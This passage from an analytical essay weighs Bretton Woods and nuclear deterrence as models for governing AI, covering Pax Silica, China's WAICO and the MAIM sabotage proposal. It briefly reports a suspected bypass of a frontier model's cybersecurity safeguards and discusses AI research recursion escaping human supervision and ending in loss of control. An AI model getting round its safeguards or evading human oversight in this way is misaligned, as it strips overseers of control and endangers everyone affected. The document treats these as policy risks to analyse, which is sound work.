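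The wartime alliance provided the opportunity for an agreement and much of the leverage to reach it. It also helped the Treasury sell the agreement at home, through a lecture campaign that presented stable currencies as a defence against a third world war. Mikesell thinks the bill passed Congress in July 1945 because of party loyalty and this association with peace, rather than because legislators believed in its economics. However, the alliance can't explain why the Fund survived, because it did little to bind its members once Germany and Japan were defeated.

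Memories of the Depression had discredited most of the alternatives. In a comment published with Ikenberry's chapter, the political scientist John Odell calls this a real political advantage for the plan that later reformers may not have had. But the two countries remembered the period differently. British economists associated leaving gold in 1931 with recovery, while Hull blamed trade barriers and blocs. Memories of hardship had also not been enough to produce agreement in 1933, when a world economic conference in London failed and Roosevelt declared that a sound domestic economy mattered more than the price of the currency.

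Ikenberry's explanation stresses agreement among experts. When the trade talks stalled, the British and American treasuries shifted the discussion to money, where economists on both sides wanted to combine open trade with full-employment policies. Their plan appealed to both free traders and economic planners, partly because its sponsors described it differently to each audience. Keynes told the House of Lords that it was "the exact opposite of the gold standard", while White told Congress that it was consistent with a modern version of one. Odell wanted more evidence that politicians had been looking for a middle way. The Soviet case is a more serious problem, because Soviet experts also favoured membership but their government overruled them. Experts seem to have been able to shape a deal that political leaders already wanted, but not to make leaders want one.

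The last explanation is that only members could borrow from the Fund or the Bank, which mattered to countries short of capital. Britain, however, did not expect to borrow from the Bank and found the Fund's credit too small. Access to credit therefore probably explains the decisions of smaller states better than that of Britain, the only state besides the United States whose consent was essential.

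### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The Soviet Union obtained much of what it asked for at the conference but did not join the institutions created there. In *The "New World Economic Order" and the Cold War*, Lipkin shows from Soviet archives that Soviet officials first saw the plans as an Anglo-American attempt to run the postwar world. They came to prefer Keynes's Clearing Union because it required the fewest obligations, but the government backed White's plan because it expected to need American credit and trade. In a 1944 telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov says that most Soviet experts object to parts of the Fund but will support it if Washington needs the Soviet vote.

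The Americans made large concessions to keep the Soviet Union in. White's first table had given it a quota of $164 million, about a seventh of its final quota. The gold it contributed to the Fund would stay in Moscow, and it could change the rouble's par value without the Fund's permission if this did not affect other members' trade. When the Soviet government refused to subscribe as much to the Bank as to the Fund, White raised the American subscription to help fill the gap. The Soviet government then accepted the full amount at the closing session. In March 1945 it set up a commission to prepare for membership.

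According to an official IMF history, 29 countries established the Fund on 27 December 1945. Two days later the Soviet government told Washington that it could not sign for now. Historians disagree about why. Lipkin emphasises that the Soviet Union had failed to get the large American loan it wanted, while Britain and France were receiving money. In May 1946 a Soviet draft still offered membership in exchange for a $1 billion loan and a settlement of Lend-Lease accounts. Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, attributes the refusal to the Kremlin's Cold War calculations. Minkova (2017), in *The Soviet delegation considers USSR joining the International Monetary Fund advisable*, also finds exclusively political reasons, and dates the change of course to autumn 1945. Mikesell suspected that Soviet leaders feared that officials who worked with the West would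 become disloyal. He also recalls that they treated their gold reserves, which members had to report, as a military secret.

These accounts are partly compatible. A loan might still have secured Soviet membership in early 1946, but Stalin was furious about the concessions in the May draft, so the political will was already weak. By October 1947 Soviet representatives were attacking both institutions at the United Nations. The United States had offered generous terms within the agreement, but the Soviet Union most wanted a loan outside it. Unlike an arms treaty, the agreement could work without the Soviet Union, because the other members could still trade with one another.

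### A late start and the end in 1971

For more than a decade the system did not work as designed. In 1947 European countries were running out of dollars, and the Fund limited its lending for fear of exhausting its resources. The United States paid for much of the recovery through the Marshall Plan instead, and from 1950 western European governments settled debts with one another through a separate European Payments Union. The main western European countries did not make their currencies convertible for ordinary trade payments until the end of 1958.

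By then the dollars that other countries held as reserves had become a new problem, because they were claims on American gold. The price of that gold had been set in 1934, and the dollar had lost much of its purchasing power since. MoneyWeek's *Bretton Woods* attributes the system's collapse to the growing drain on US gold reserves. The United States could have defended the price by raising interest rates and cutting spending, but that would have put people out of work. Instead, on 15 August 1971, President Nixon stopped converting dollars into gold. Governments tried a new set of fixed exchange rates and abandoned them in 1973.

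The system had run as intended for less than 13 years. The United States had also reversed its position on whether countries with surpluses should have to adjust. In 1943 it refused to let others penalise it for its surpluses, but in 1971 it was pressing West Germany and Japan to raise the value of their currencies because they had surpluses. No other member could make the United States keep its promise to exchange dollars for gold.

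### What people mean by "Bretton Woods"

Scholars disagree about when the Bretton Woods system existed. The first major study of the conference declared the system dead by 1949, while a later historian thinks it did not begin until the late 1950s. Hamilton traces such disagreements to four definitions of Bretton Woods.

| What "Bretton Woods" refers to | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| The institutions: the IMF and the World Bank, often with the postwar trade rules | Still largely in place |
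| A bargain that let states limit capital flows so that they could keep trade open | Until the controls gave way, from the late 1960s |
| The principle that world economic rules should leave governments room for full employment and welfare | Until the turn to freer markets, complete by the 1980s and 1990s |
| The ambitious original vision, including Keynes's shared burden of adjustment | Never put into practice |

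Some proposals for AI call for a new Bretton Woods, which could mean any of these. The institutions have lasted longest, but they now serve different purposes from those their founders intended. Under any of the definitions, Bretton Woods is a weak precedent for reconciling rivals. In Hamilton's account, the postwar economic order became part of the contest with the Soviet Union and strengthened the Western side.

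### What an imitation would need

An AI agreement modeled on Bretton Woods would need a state or small group of states that can supply most of the benefits. The American quota in the International Monetary Fund was nearly a third of the planned total, and American money outside the Fund mattered even more. The few states whose consent is essential would have to settle the main terms before a wider conference. The benefits would also have to be worth more to those states than their best alternative, a condition that Bretton Woods met for Britain only with a separate loan.

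Rules for AI would have to leave governments enough control over domestic policy to win ratification, as Bretton Woods did by allowing adjustable exchange-rate pegs and capital controls. Hamilton argues that cooperation lasted only while it was confined to shared problems and left each country to set its own economic policy. Agreement was also easier because Bretton Woods had one main purpose, to prevent another depression, and because recent experience had discredited the alternatives.

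An agreement that has to include a rival would need more than the founders of Bretton Woods achieved in 1944, starting with an offer of what the rival most wants, even if that lies outside the agreement. To last through a shift in power, it would also need either rules that the leading state will still accept when they begin to work against its interests, or a way for the other states to deter that state from leaving.

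## Proposals for an economic order for AI

Some people who want an economic order for AI modelled on the postwar one propose an international supervisor that watches for dangers to every country, as the IMF now does for the world economy. Others want the United States to lead a coalition that supplies chips and AI models to members that follow common rules. China has founded its own organisation, which promises poorer countries a share in the technology.

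| | International supervisor | US-led coalition | China's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | All the main AI states and companies | States that supply chips, minerals, energy or capital | 29 founding states, including Russia and Indonesia |
| What members get | Warnings, and help in a crisis | Chips, models, finance and easier trade | Training, joint projects and contact with suppliers |
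| What they give up | Some control over their AI companies | Some freedom to regulate AI and to trade in sensitive technology | Little beyond support for general principles |
| What happens to a violator | An unspecified cost | Washington can refuse it chips | Official summaries mention no penalty |

### A supervisor for shared risks

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argued for a supervisor for AI in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They call their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy, in which financial authorities guard against threats to the whole financial system as well as to single banks. They model it on the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis. These bodies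 try to prevent financial crises without stifling growth.

Bremmer and Suleyman would divide the work of governing AI between several institutions. A scientific panel like the UN's climate panel would report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The United States and China would agree on limits, with a third party to check chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would look for weaknesses that could let an AI crisis spread between countries, and coordinate the response.

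Regulators would monitor the whole supply chain, from chip factories to end users, and have direct access to the most important models. Developers would have to prove that their systems were reasonably safe. If someone published an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. AI companies would sign the agreements alongside governments, because they control the technology and understand it best, but governments would keep a final veto.

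The FSB has nothing like this power. It makes recommendations, and its members decide whether to carry them out under their own laws. The IMF's advice carries more weight, but mainly with countries that need to borrow from it, and an AI board would have no loans to withhold. Bremmer and Suleyman want leaving to be "costly enough to deter noncompliance", but they don't say what a country would lose by leaving. They also think a single badly governed country could undo the system, which is hard to reconcile with a veto for every government. Taking down a published model would often come too late anyway. Meta's Llama-1, which they mention, leaked online within days of its release.

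In 2023 they conceded that few powerful groups wanted to contain AI, and the Trump administration has since rejected this kind of body. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*. A board that only collected information and issued warnings would require much less from governments, and it is the only version for which the FSB is a real precedent.

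### An American coalition

In 2025 some writers argued that the United States was missing its "Bretton Woods moment" because it wanted to dominate AI but was neglecting the multilateral institutions that had turned its earlier economic lead into lasting influence. NYU DRI's *America’s AI Problem Isn’t Technology—It’s Thinking Too Transactionally* similarly criticizes today's preference for separate deals, contrasting it with Bretton Woods and the Marshall Plan. Shanmugaratnam (2025), the president of Singapore, agreed in his *2025 Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture* that the United States had paid large dues to support the postwar system and earned much more in return, but he saw little prospect of a dominant power doing so again.

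Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) present the most detailed plan for an American-led system in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, while China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. *The Compute Coalition* argues that the United States still can't build everything at home, because it is running short of grid connections and of communities willing to accept data centres.

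In their financial model, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay costs about $550 million of that, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Getting from project approval to the first running chips takes about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 42 in Germany. Another year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but less than the United States, its main allies and India combined. American allies can therefore offer generating capacity as well as votes.

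The coalition would be an informal network of democracies. Members could speed up approval of one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests and agree on how to report incidents. The United States could also give members preferential access to chips, as the Biden administration planned to do with its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather negotiate such rules with allies than impose them. They expect a clear lead for democracies to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead allows more care.

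The United States has already adopted parts of this plan. Under the American AI Exports Program, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. *Tokenpolitik*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the public financing available for such exports, including loans, guarantees and insurance from the Export-Import Bank. The International Development Finance Corporation reports that partner governments now ask for data-centre investment more than anything else. The Commerce Department has also approved large chip purchases by G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

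Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a club. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). *From Pax Americana to Pax Silica* (Gabai, 2026) explains the early membership by what each country adds to the supply chain. For instance, South Korea makes memory chips, while Qatar and the UAE have cheap energy and capital. Taiwan endorsed the principles but did not sign, partly because of its disputed diplomatic status.

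So far the benefits of membership are modest. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported plans for a "Pax Pass", which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. The Philippines, which expects to sign a framework agreement by the end of 2026, has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre that would be the coalition's first such site. Critics say the centre would displace farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

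Members promise to restrict access to the technology more than they promise to restrict how it is built. In a separate statement in June 2026, 35 signatories committed themselves to policies that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as favouring growth over strict AI regulation. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technologies and to set up working groups, including one on security and resilience. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, did not sign, although The National had listed it as a member of Pax Silica in June.

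None of this is binding. *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (ABC Color, June 2026) described the alliance as resting on declarations of principle. Gabai thinks its power lies in an informal hierarchy, in which close allies help design the system while other members get chips and services on terms that Washington sets and can revoke. The United States also makes exceptions for its own companies. Nvidia can sell some chips to approved Chinese customers for a fee, while South Korea and Japan may lose Chinese sales by following the same controls.

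### Compute as a currency

Two other CSIS proposals would use this coalition to strengthen the dollar. After the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, oil exporters kept selling oil for dollars and put much of the money into American banks and government debt. Navin Girishankar argues in CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance* that chips could support a similar arrangement. The Commerce Department would license advanced chips only to countries that promised to charge in dollars, or in digital coins backed by dollars, for the AI services they export. Members would get faster licences, access to critical minerals and protection from Chinese economic pressure. A country that broke its promise would presumably lose its licences.

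In CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, Benjamin Jensen proposes that buyers price tokens in dollars and trade them on futures markets, so that a company could fix its AI costs in advance. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. The United States could also sell allies extra capacity in an emergency. Jensen intends both proposals to keep demand for dollars high and American borrowing cheap.

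Neither of them turns compute into money, and compute would make a poor currency. Governments can hold gold or dollars for decades, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre replaces its chips every four years. Tokens aren't interchangeable, because a strong model can do more with each one. Jensen recognises this and wants prices to reflect verified work instead of raw output. Compute is more like oil, which people buy with money. Girishankar notes that compute is harder to track than oil, since a medical AI trained in Abu Dhabi might serve a hospital in Berlin from computers on three continents. A tokendollar might help the US Treasury, but it wouldn't limit what anyone builds or does with AI.

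### China's offer

China's terms are easier to accept. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference* lists WAICO's goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and governance. WAICO is also meant to run a platform that matches countries that need AI with suppliers.

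The next day President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and promised cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also called for AI to stay under human control and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security. That objection was probably aimed at American chip controls.

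Countries can get much of what China offers without joining WAICO. Anyone can download its open-weight models, and Huawei sells governments packages that include data centres, cloud services, chips and training. *Tokenpolitik* points out that a weaker chip can still appeal to a developing country if it comes in an affordable package from a supplier that already knows the national telephone network. Huawei has built such relationships in countries including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. If outsiders can get the same things as members, expulsion from WAICO would be a weak punishment.

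Countries can also join both groups. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and The National lists it as part of Pax Silica too. As long as smaller states can benefit from both, neither China nor the United States can demand much from them in return.

It is unclear how much influence WAICO will bring China. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected the American rejection of global governance to make China more influential in international organisations, but thought the organisations themselves might matter less. The United States has not abandoned such forums completely. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, including China's representatives, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), treats the statement as the beginning of an American answer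 to WAICO.

### Can access to compute work like credit?

Compute resembles IMF credit in that the supplier can give it out gradually and stop. The IMF pays many loans in instalments and can hold back the next one if the borrower breaks the conditions. The US government can license chips in batches, and a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. Even a country with its own data centre depends on foreign suppliers, because the models it runs there fall behind without updates. A member that expects years of chips and updates therefore has a reason to follow the rules.

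A single government can cut off a member of Pax Silica from chips or models without consulting the others, and members have no agreed share of either. IMF members, by contrast, had quotas, and the Fund's 1944 articles gave a member accused of breaking its obligations the right to state its case.

On the evening of Friday, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched earlier that week. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Biswas's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, says the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends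 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, known flaws, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. British users lost access even though Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and its AI institute had helped to test Fable 5 before the launch.

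This supports the allies' fear of a sudden cut-off, but it is poor evidence that Washington uses access to coerce them. The order was a response to a suspected security flaw and demanded nothing from foreign governments. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order also didn't stop countries from moving closer to the United States. The EU, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica 11 days later, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) welcomed better coordination among trusted allies.

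Signing a non-binding declaration commits a government to little, however, so it shows less about trust than spending does. Even before the order, Phillips-Robins and colleagues described allies' worries about American reliability as understandable and noted that France and the UAE were planning a joint data-centre project worth more than $30 billion. They argue that hosting data centres could give such countries some protection, because a credible threat to shut down even a small share of the world's compute would give them leverage.

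### Why an AI lead is not like money

Money is useful because other people accept it, so each country that used the dollar made it more useful to the others. The United States could therefore gain by bringing more members into Bretton Woods. A lead in AI, however, is valuable partly because others lack it. If the United States gave its best model to every ally, and eventually to China, it would lose much of the advantage that makes its leadership attractive.

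This objection applies more to frontier capabilities than to ordinary AI products. American companies gain when more countries buy their chips and build software on them, much as the United States gained when more countries used dollars. A club could therefore share chips and most released models fairly generously. It would have trouble sharing the strongest systems, as the Fable 5 order showed, and common safety rules matter most for those systems.

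Open weights make it harder to exclude anyone from using AI models, because a country that lost access to American models could switch to an open one only a few months behind. American chips would be harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was between 1% and 4% of the American total. For now, the threat to withhold chips is therefore much stronger than the threat to withhold models.

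A coalition that leaves out China, the main rival, can still secure its supplies, much as the IMF operated without the Soviet Union. But it can't stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model or losing control of one. As in the earlier worked example, the American side would still face a rival that might race.

### Could chips buy Chinese restraint?

Washington might help bring China into an agreement by offering to relax export controls in return for limits on dangerous AI. Advanced chips are China's most obvious need in AI, and could be an incentive like the American loan that Soviet leaders wanted in 1945. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that the two governments also share an interest in making open models refuse to help users create pandemic pathogens.

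But the United States can't take chips back once it has sold them, and China could use them to close the gap and then ignore the limits. Rented computing power would be a safer concession, because the supplier can cut it off if China cheats. American policy is moving the other way. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. This could be a way to gain something to trade later. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising "exclusive groupings".

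China has leverage too. It produces 98% of the world's gallium and at least 60% of its germanium, both of which chipmakers need, and Gabai reports that it has already restricted exports of the two metals. American leverage may be declining. According to InfoCom, Nvidia said in its annual report that it had effectively lost access to China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. If Washington wants to exchange chips for limits on AI, it will probably get better terms before Huawei can meet Chinese demand. Selling some of the chips for a fee, as it does now, uses up part of that leverage without securing any such limits.

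## Nuclear deterrence as a model

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh any gain from the act. Unlike arms control, in which rivals agree on limits, it doesn't require an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other well before they capped their missiles, so governments that can't agree on an AI treaty might still restrain one another through fear.

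Cold War governments did not rely on fear alone for long. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening all-out nuclear war risked such catastrophe that the threat was not credible. The United States developed smaller military options and later sought treaties to limit arsenals and tests. Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to move quickly to the treaty stage with AI.

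### What mutual assured destruction requires

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a situation in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. It depends on four conditions. Each side must have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate, which is why nuclear states keep some on submarines and mobile launchers. The victim must know who attacked. The attack must be impossible to miss or to mistake for something else. And retaliation must do more damage than any government would accept in exchange for what it hoped to gain by attacking.

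James Fearon, who built the model of bargaining and enforcement, discusses nuclear deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

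The same example shows a limit of deterrence. American nuclear superiority has not noticeably helped Washington make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Threats have been much better at protecting territory than at preventing a determined state from building something, which is what AI deterrence would have to do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a counterpart to MAD called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". The paper is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

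The argument has four premises. A state would find a rival's bid for dominance intolerable, could see it coming, and could disable the project through anything from covert cyber operations to an open attack on data centres. The rival knows this and therefore holds back.

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, it threatens to act before a rival finishes building the system, so that the rival expects to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives American action against Iran's nuclear programme as the closest comparison.

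Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage even without a treaty, so MAIM in its simplest form does not need one. They recommend ways to make those threats less dangerous. Governments would discuss which activities they consider unacceptable, try mild interference before anything worse, and eventually inspect one another's facilities. They would also build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

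### How bad would it be to lose?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with the only superintelligent AI scientists and engineers could deploy new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. They think the most plausible route to that position is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of months into an advantage that nobody else could match.

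Fearon's objection is harder to answer, because it holds even if one country leaps ahead. To escape nuclear deterrence, that country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find new ways to deliver its weapons. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

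If Fearon is right, the country that comes second keeps its independence, though it may become much poorer than the winner. But its leaders might not believe this in time. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon also grants that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces until states adapted, and that an arms race to restore them would bring its own risks.

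Fearon takes no position on AI systems with aims of their own, so his argument leaves out one of Hendrycks and Khoja's reasons for alarm. They think recursion could end in loss of control, because people would supervise the research very little, and that even the racing country's allies would then be in danger. A second-strike force gives no protection against loss of control, but neither does winning the race, so a government that understood the danger would have its own reason to avoid recursion.

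### Seeing the bid and stopping it

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold examines the second premise. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, designs and uses of data. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for an intelligence agency to notice and assess in time. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models when Arnold wrote, some at several sites. An agent who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its methods, so the spying that MAIM depends on can raise tensions.

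These problems can cause both false alarms and missed threats. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a superintelligence project, but China is building a national cloud service. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. A state may also spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

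Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act, though one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. The first reply is a fair defence of their proposals, but it does not show that deterrence would work, because a state cannot deter a bid for superintelligence that it cannot see coming.

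The third premise looked stronger in 2025. Frontier projects needed hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories had lax security, and only a few suppliers made the essential equipment. Protecting the data centres, laboratories and suppliers would have taken time and money that companies racing each other wanted to spend on research.

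However, disabling a project may not end it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier development, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such schemes work only if successful intervention prevents smarter-than-human AI. An attack on a data centre leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. It might therefore delay the project by months, after which the victim would rebuild with better protection. States also differ in their ability to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

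### When would a state strike?

The quality of intelligence matters so much because a state's decision to launch a preventive strike depends on its estimate of the chance, p, that its rival will achieve dominance. Suppose losing the race would do the state 100 units of harm, while a strike would do it 20 and always work. The expected harm from waiting is 100p, so the state strikes when p is above 20%.

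Now suppose its intelligence agencies can say only that p lies between 5% and 50%. The expected loss from waiting then ranges from 5, which would make a strike a blunder, to 50, which would make waiting look reckless. Officials who favour peace and officials who favour war can both cite this estimate to support their case.

Arnold describes the government's dilemma over whether to strike now or wait for better information. Suppose the chance that the rival is about to win, p, is 30%, and waiting would reveal the truth. The government would then strike only if the rival was about to win, which lowers the expected cost from 20 to 6. But the breakthrough might come before the warning. If the chance of that is m, the expected cost of waiting is 6 + 24m, which exceeds 20 when m is above about 58%. If p is 50%, waiting is worse once m exceeds 25%. Faster AI progress raises m, so it makes an already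 nervous government much more likely to strike.

Two contributors to the RAND collection draw opposite lessons from this sort of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself causes disasters, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In the example, speed on its own raises m, so Kreps's remedy helps only if the race also becomes transparent.

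The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. It equals the harm that striking would do to the attacker, divided by the harm that losing would do to it, and divided again by the chance that the strike works.

| Situation | Cost of losing | Cost of striking | Chance the strike works | Strike when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Projects are harder to disable | 100 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
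| The loser remains fairly secure | 40 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| The striker also loses its own data centres | 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% |

The third case is roughly Fearon's view. If leaders shared it, an estimate of 5% to 50% would no longer support a strike.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make projects harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, an approach inspired by the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable and treats some kinds of protection as an escalation. The nuclear record supports either side, depending on whether a data centre is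 more like a missile or a city. Protecting missiles made the Cold War safer because it preserved the ability to retaliate, whereas protecting cities threatened to make retaliation useless. A rival might see a hardened superintelligence project as more like a protected city, since the hardening would shield a bid for dominance.

### Would the rival hold back?

The final premise is the weakest. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, objects that a state loses much the same whether it gives up its project or a rival destroys it. Either way it ends up without the system, so it may as well try to build it.

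Suppose that success is worth 100 to the racing state and the project costs 10. If sabotage only stops the project, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 90%. If successful sabotage also caused a further loss of 100, that threshold would fall to 45%. MAD includes a further loss of this kind, on a vast scale, but MAIM includes one only if the two countries add penalties to it.

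Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Rivals would begin with limited interference and make clear what would follow, which would push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist against such a response. But this reply partly changes the claim, because repeated sabotage that slows a race is a way of conducting it, and each round gives the victim a chance to retaliate.

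Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja think neither matters, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project even if nobody can prove who carried it out. Their argument holds for the decision to race, but a nuclear power that loses a data centre may still answer with force or blame the wrong country. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Defenders of MAIM reply that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression, and that international norms will come to allow sabotage as self-defence. Until they do, a government whose project is sabotaged would probably see an ordinary attack on its territory.

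Several critics add that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human involvement. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has yet used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone can see a national blackout, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, inside its own buildings.

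### Vulnerability by agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses deterrence differently. In its "Plan A" scenario, written mainly as a recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The world also "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, lists this as one of five mechanisms, along with monitoring data centres and limiting how fast countries can add compute and robots.

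The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the resulting stalemate, in which each country can destroy the other's compute if it is willing to lose its own in return.

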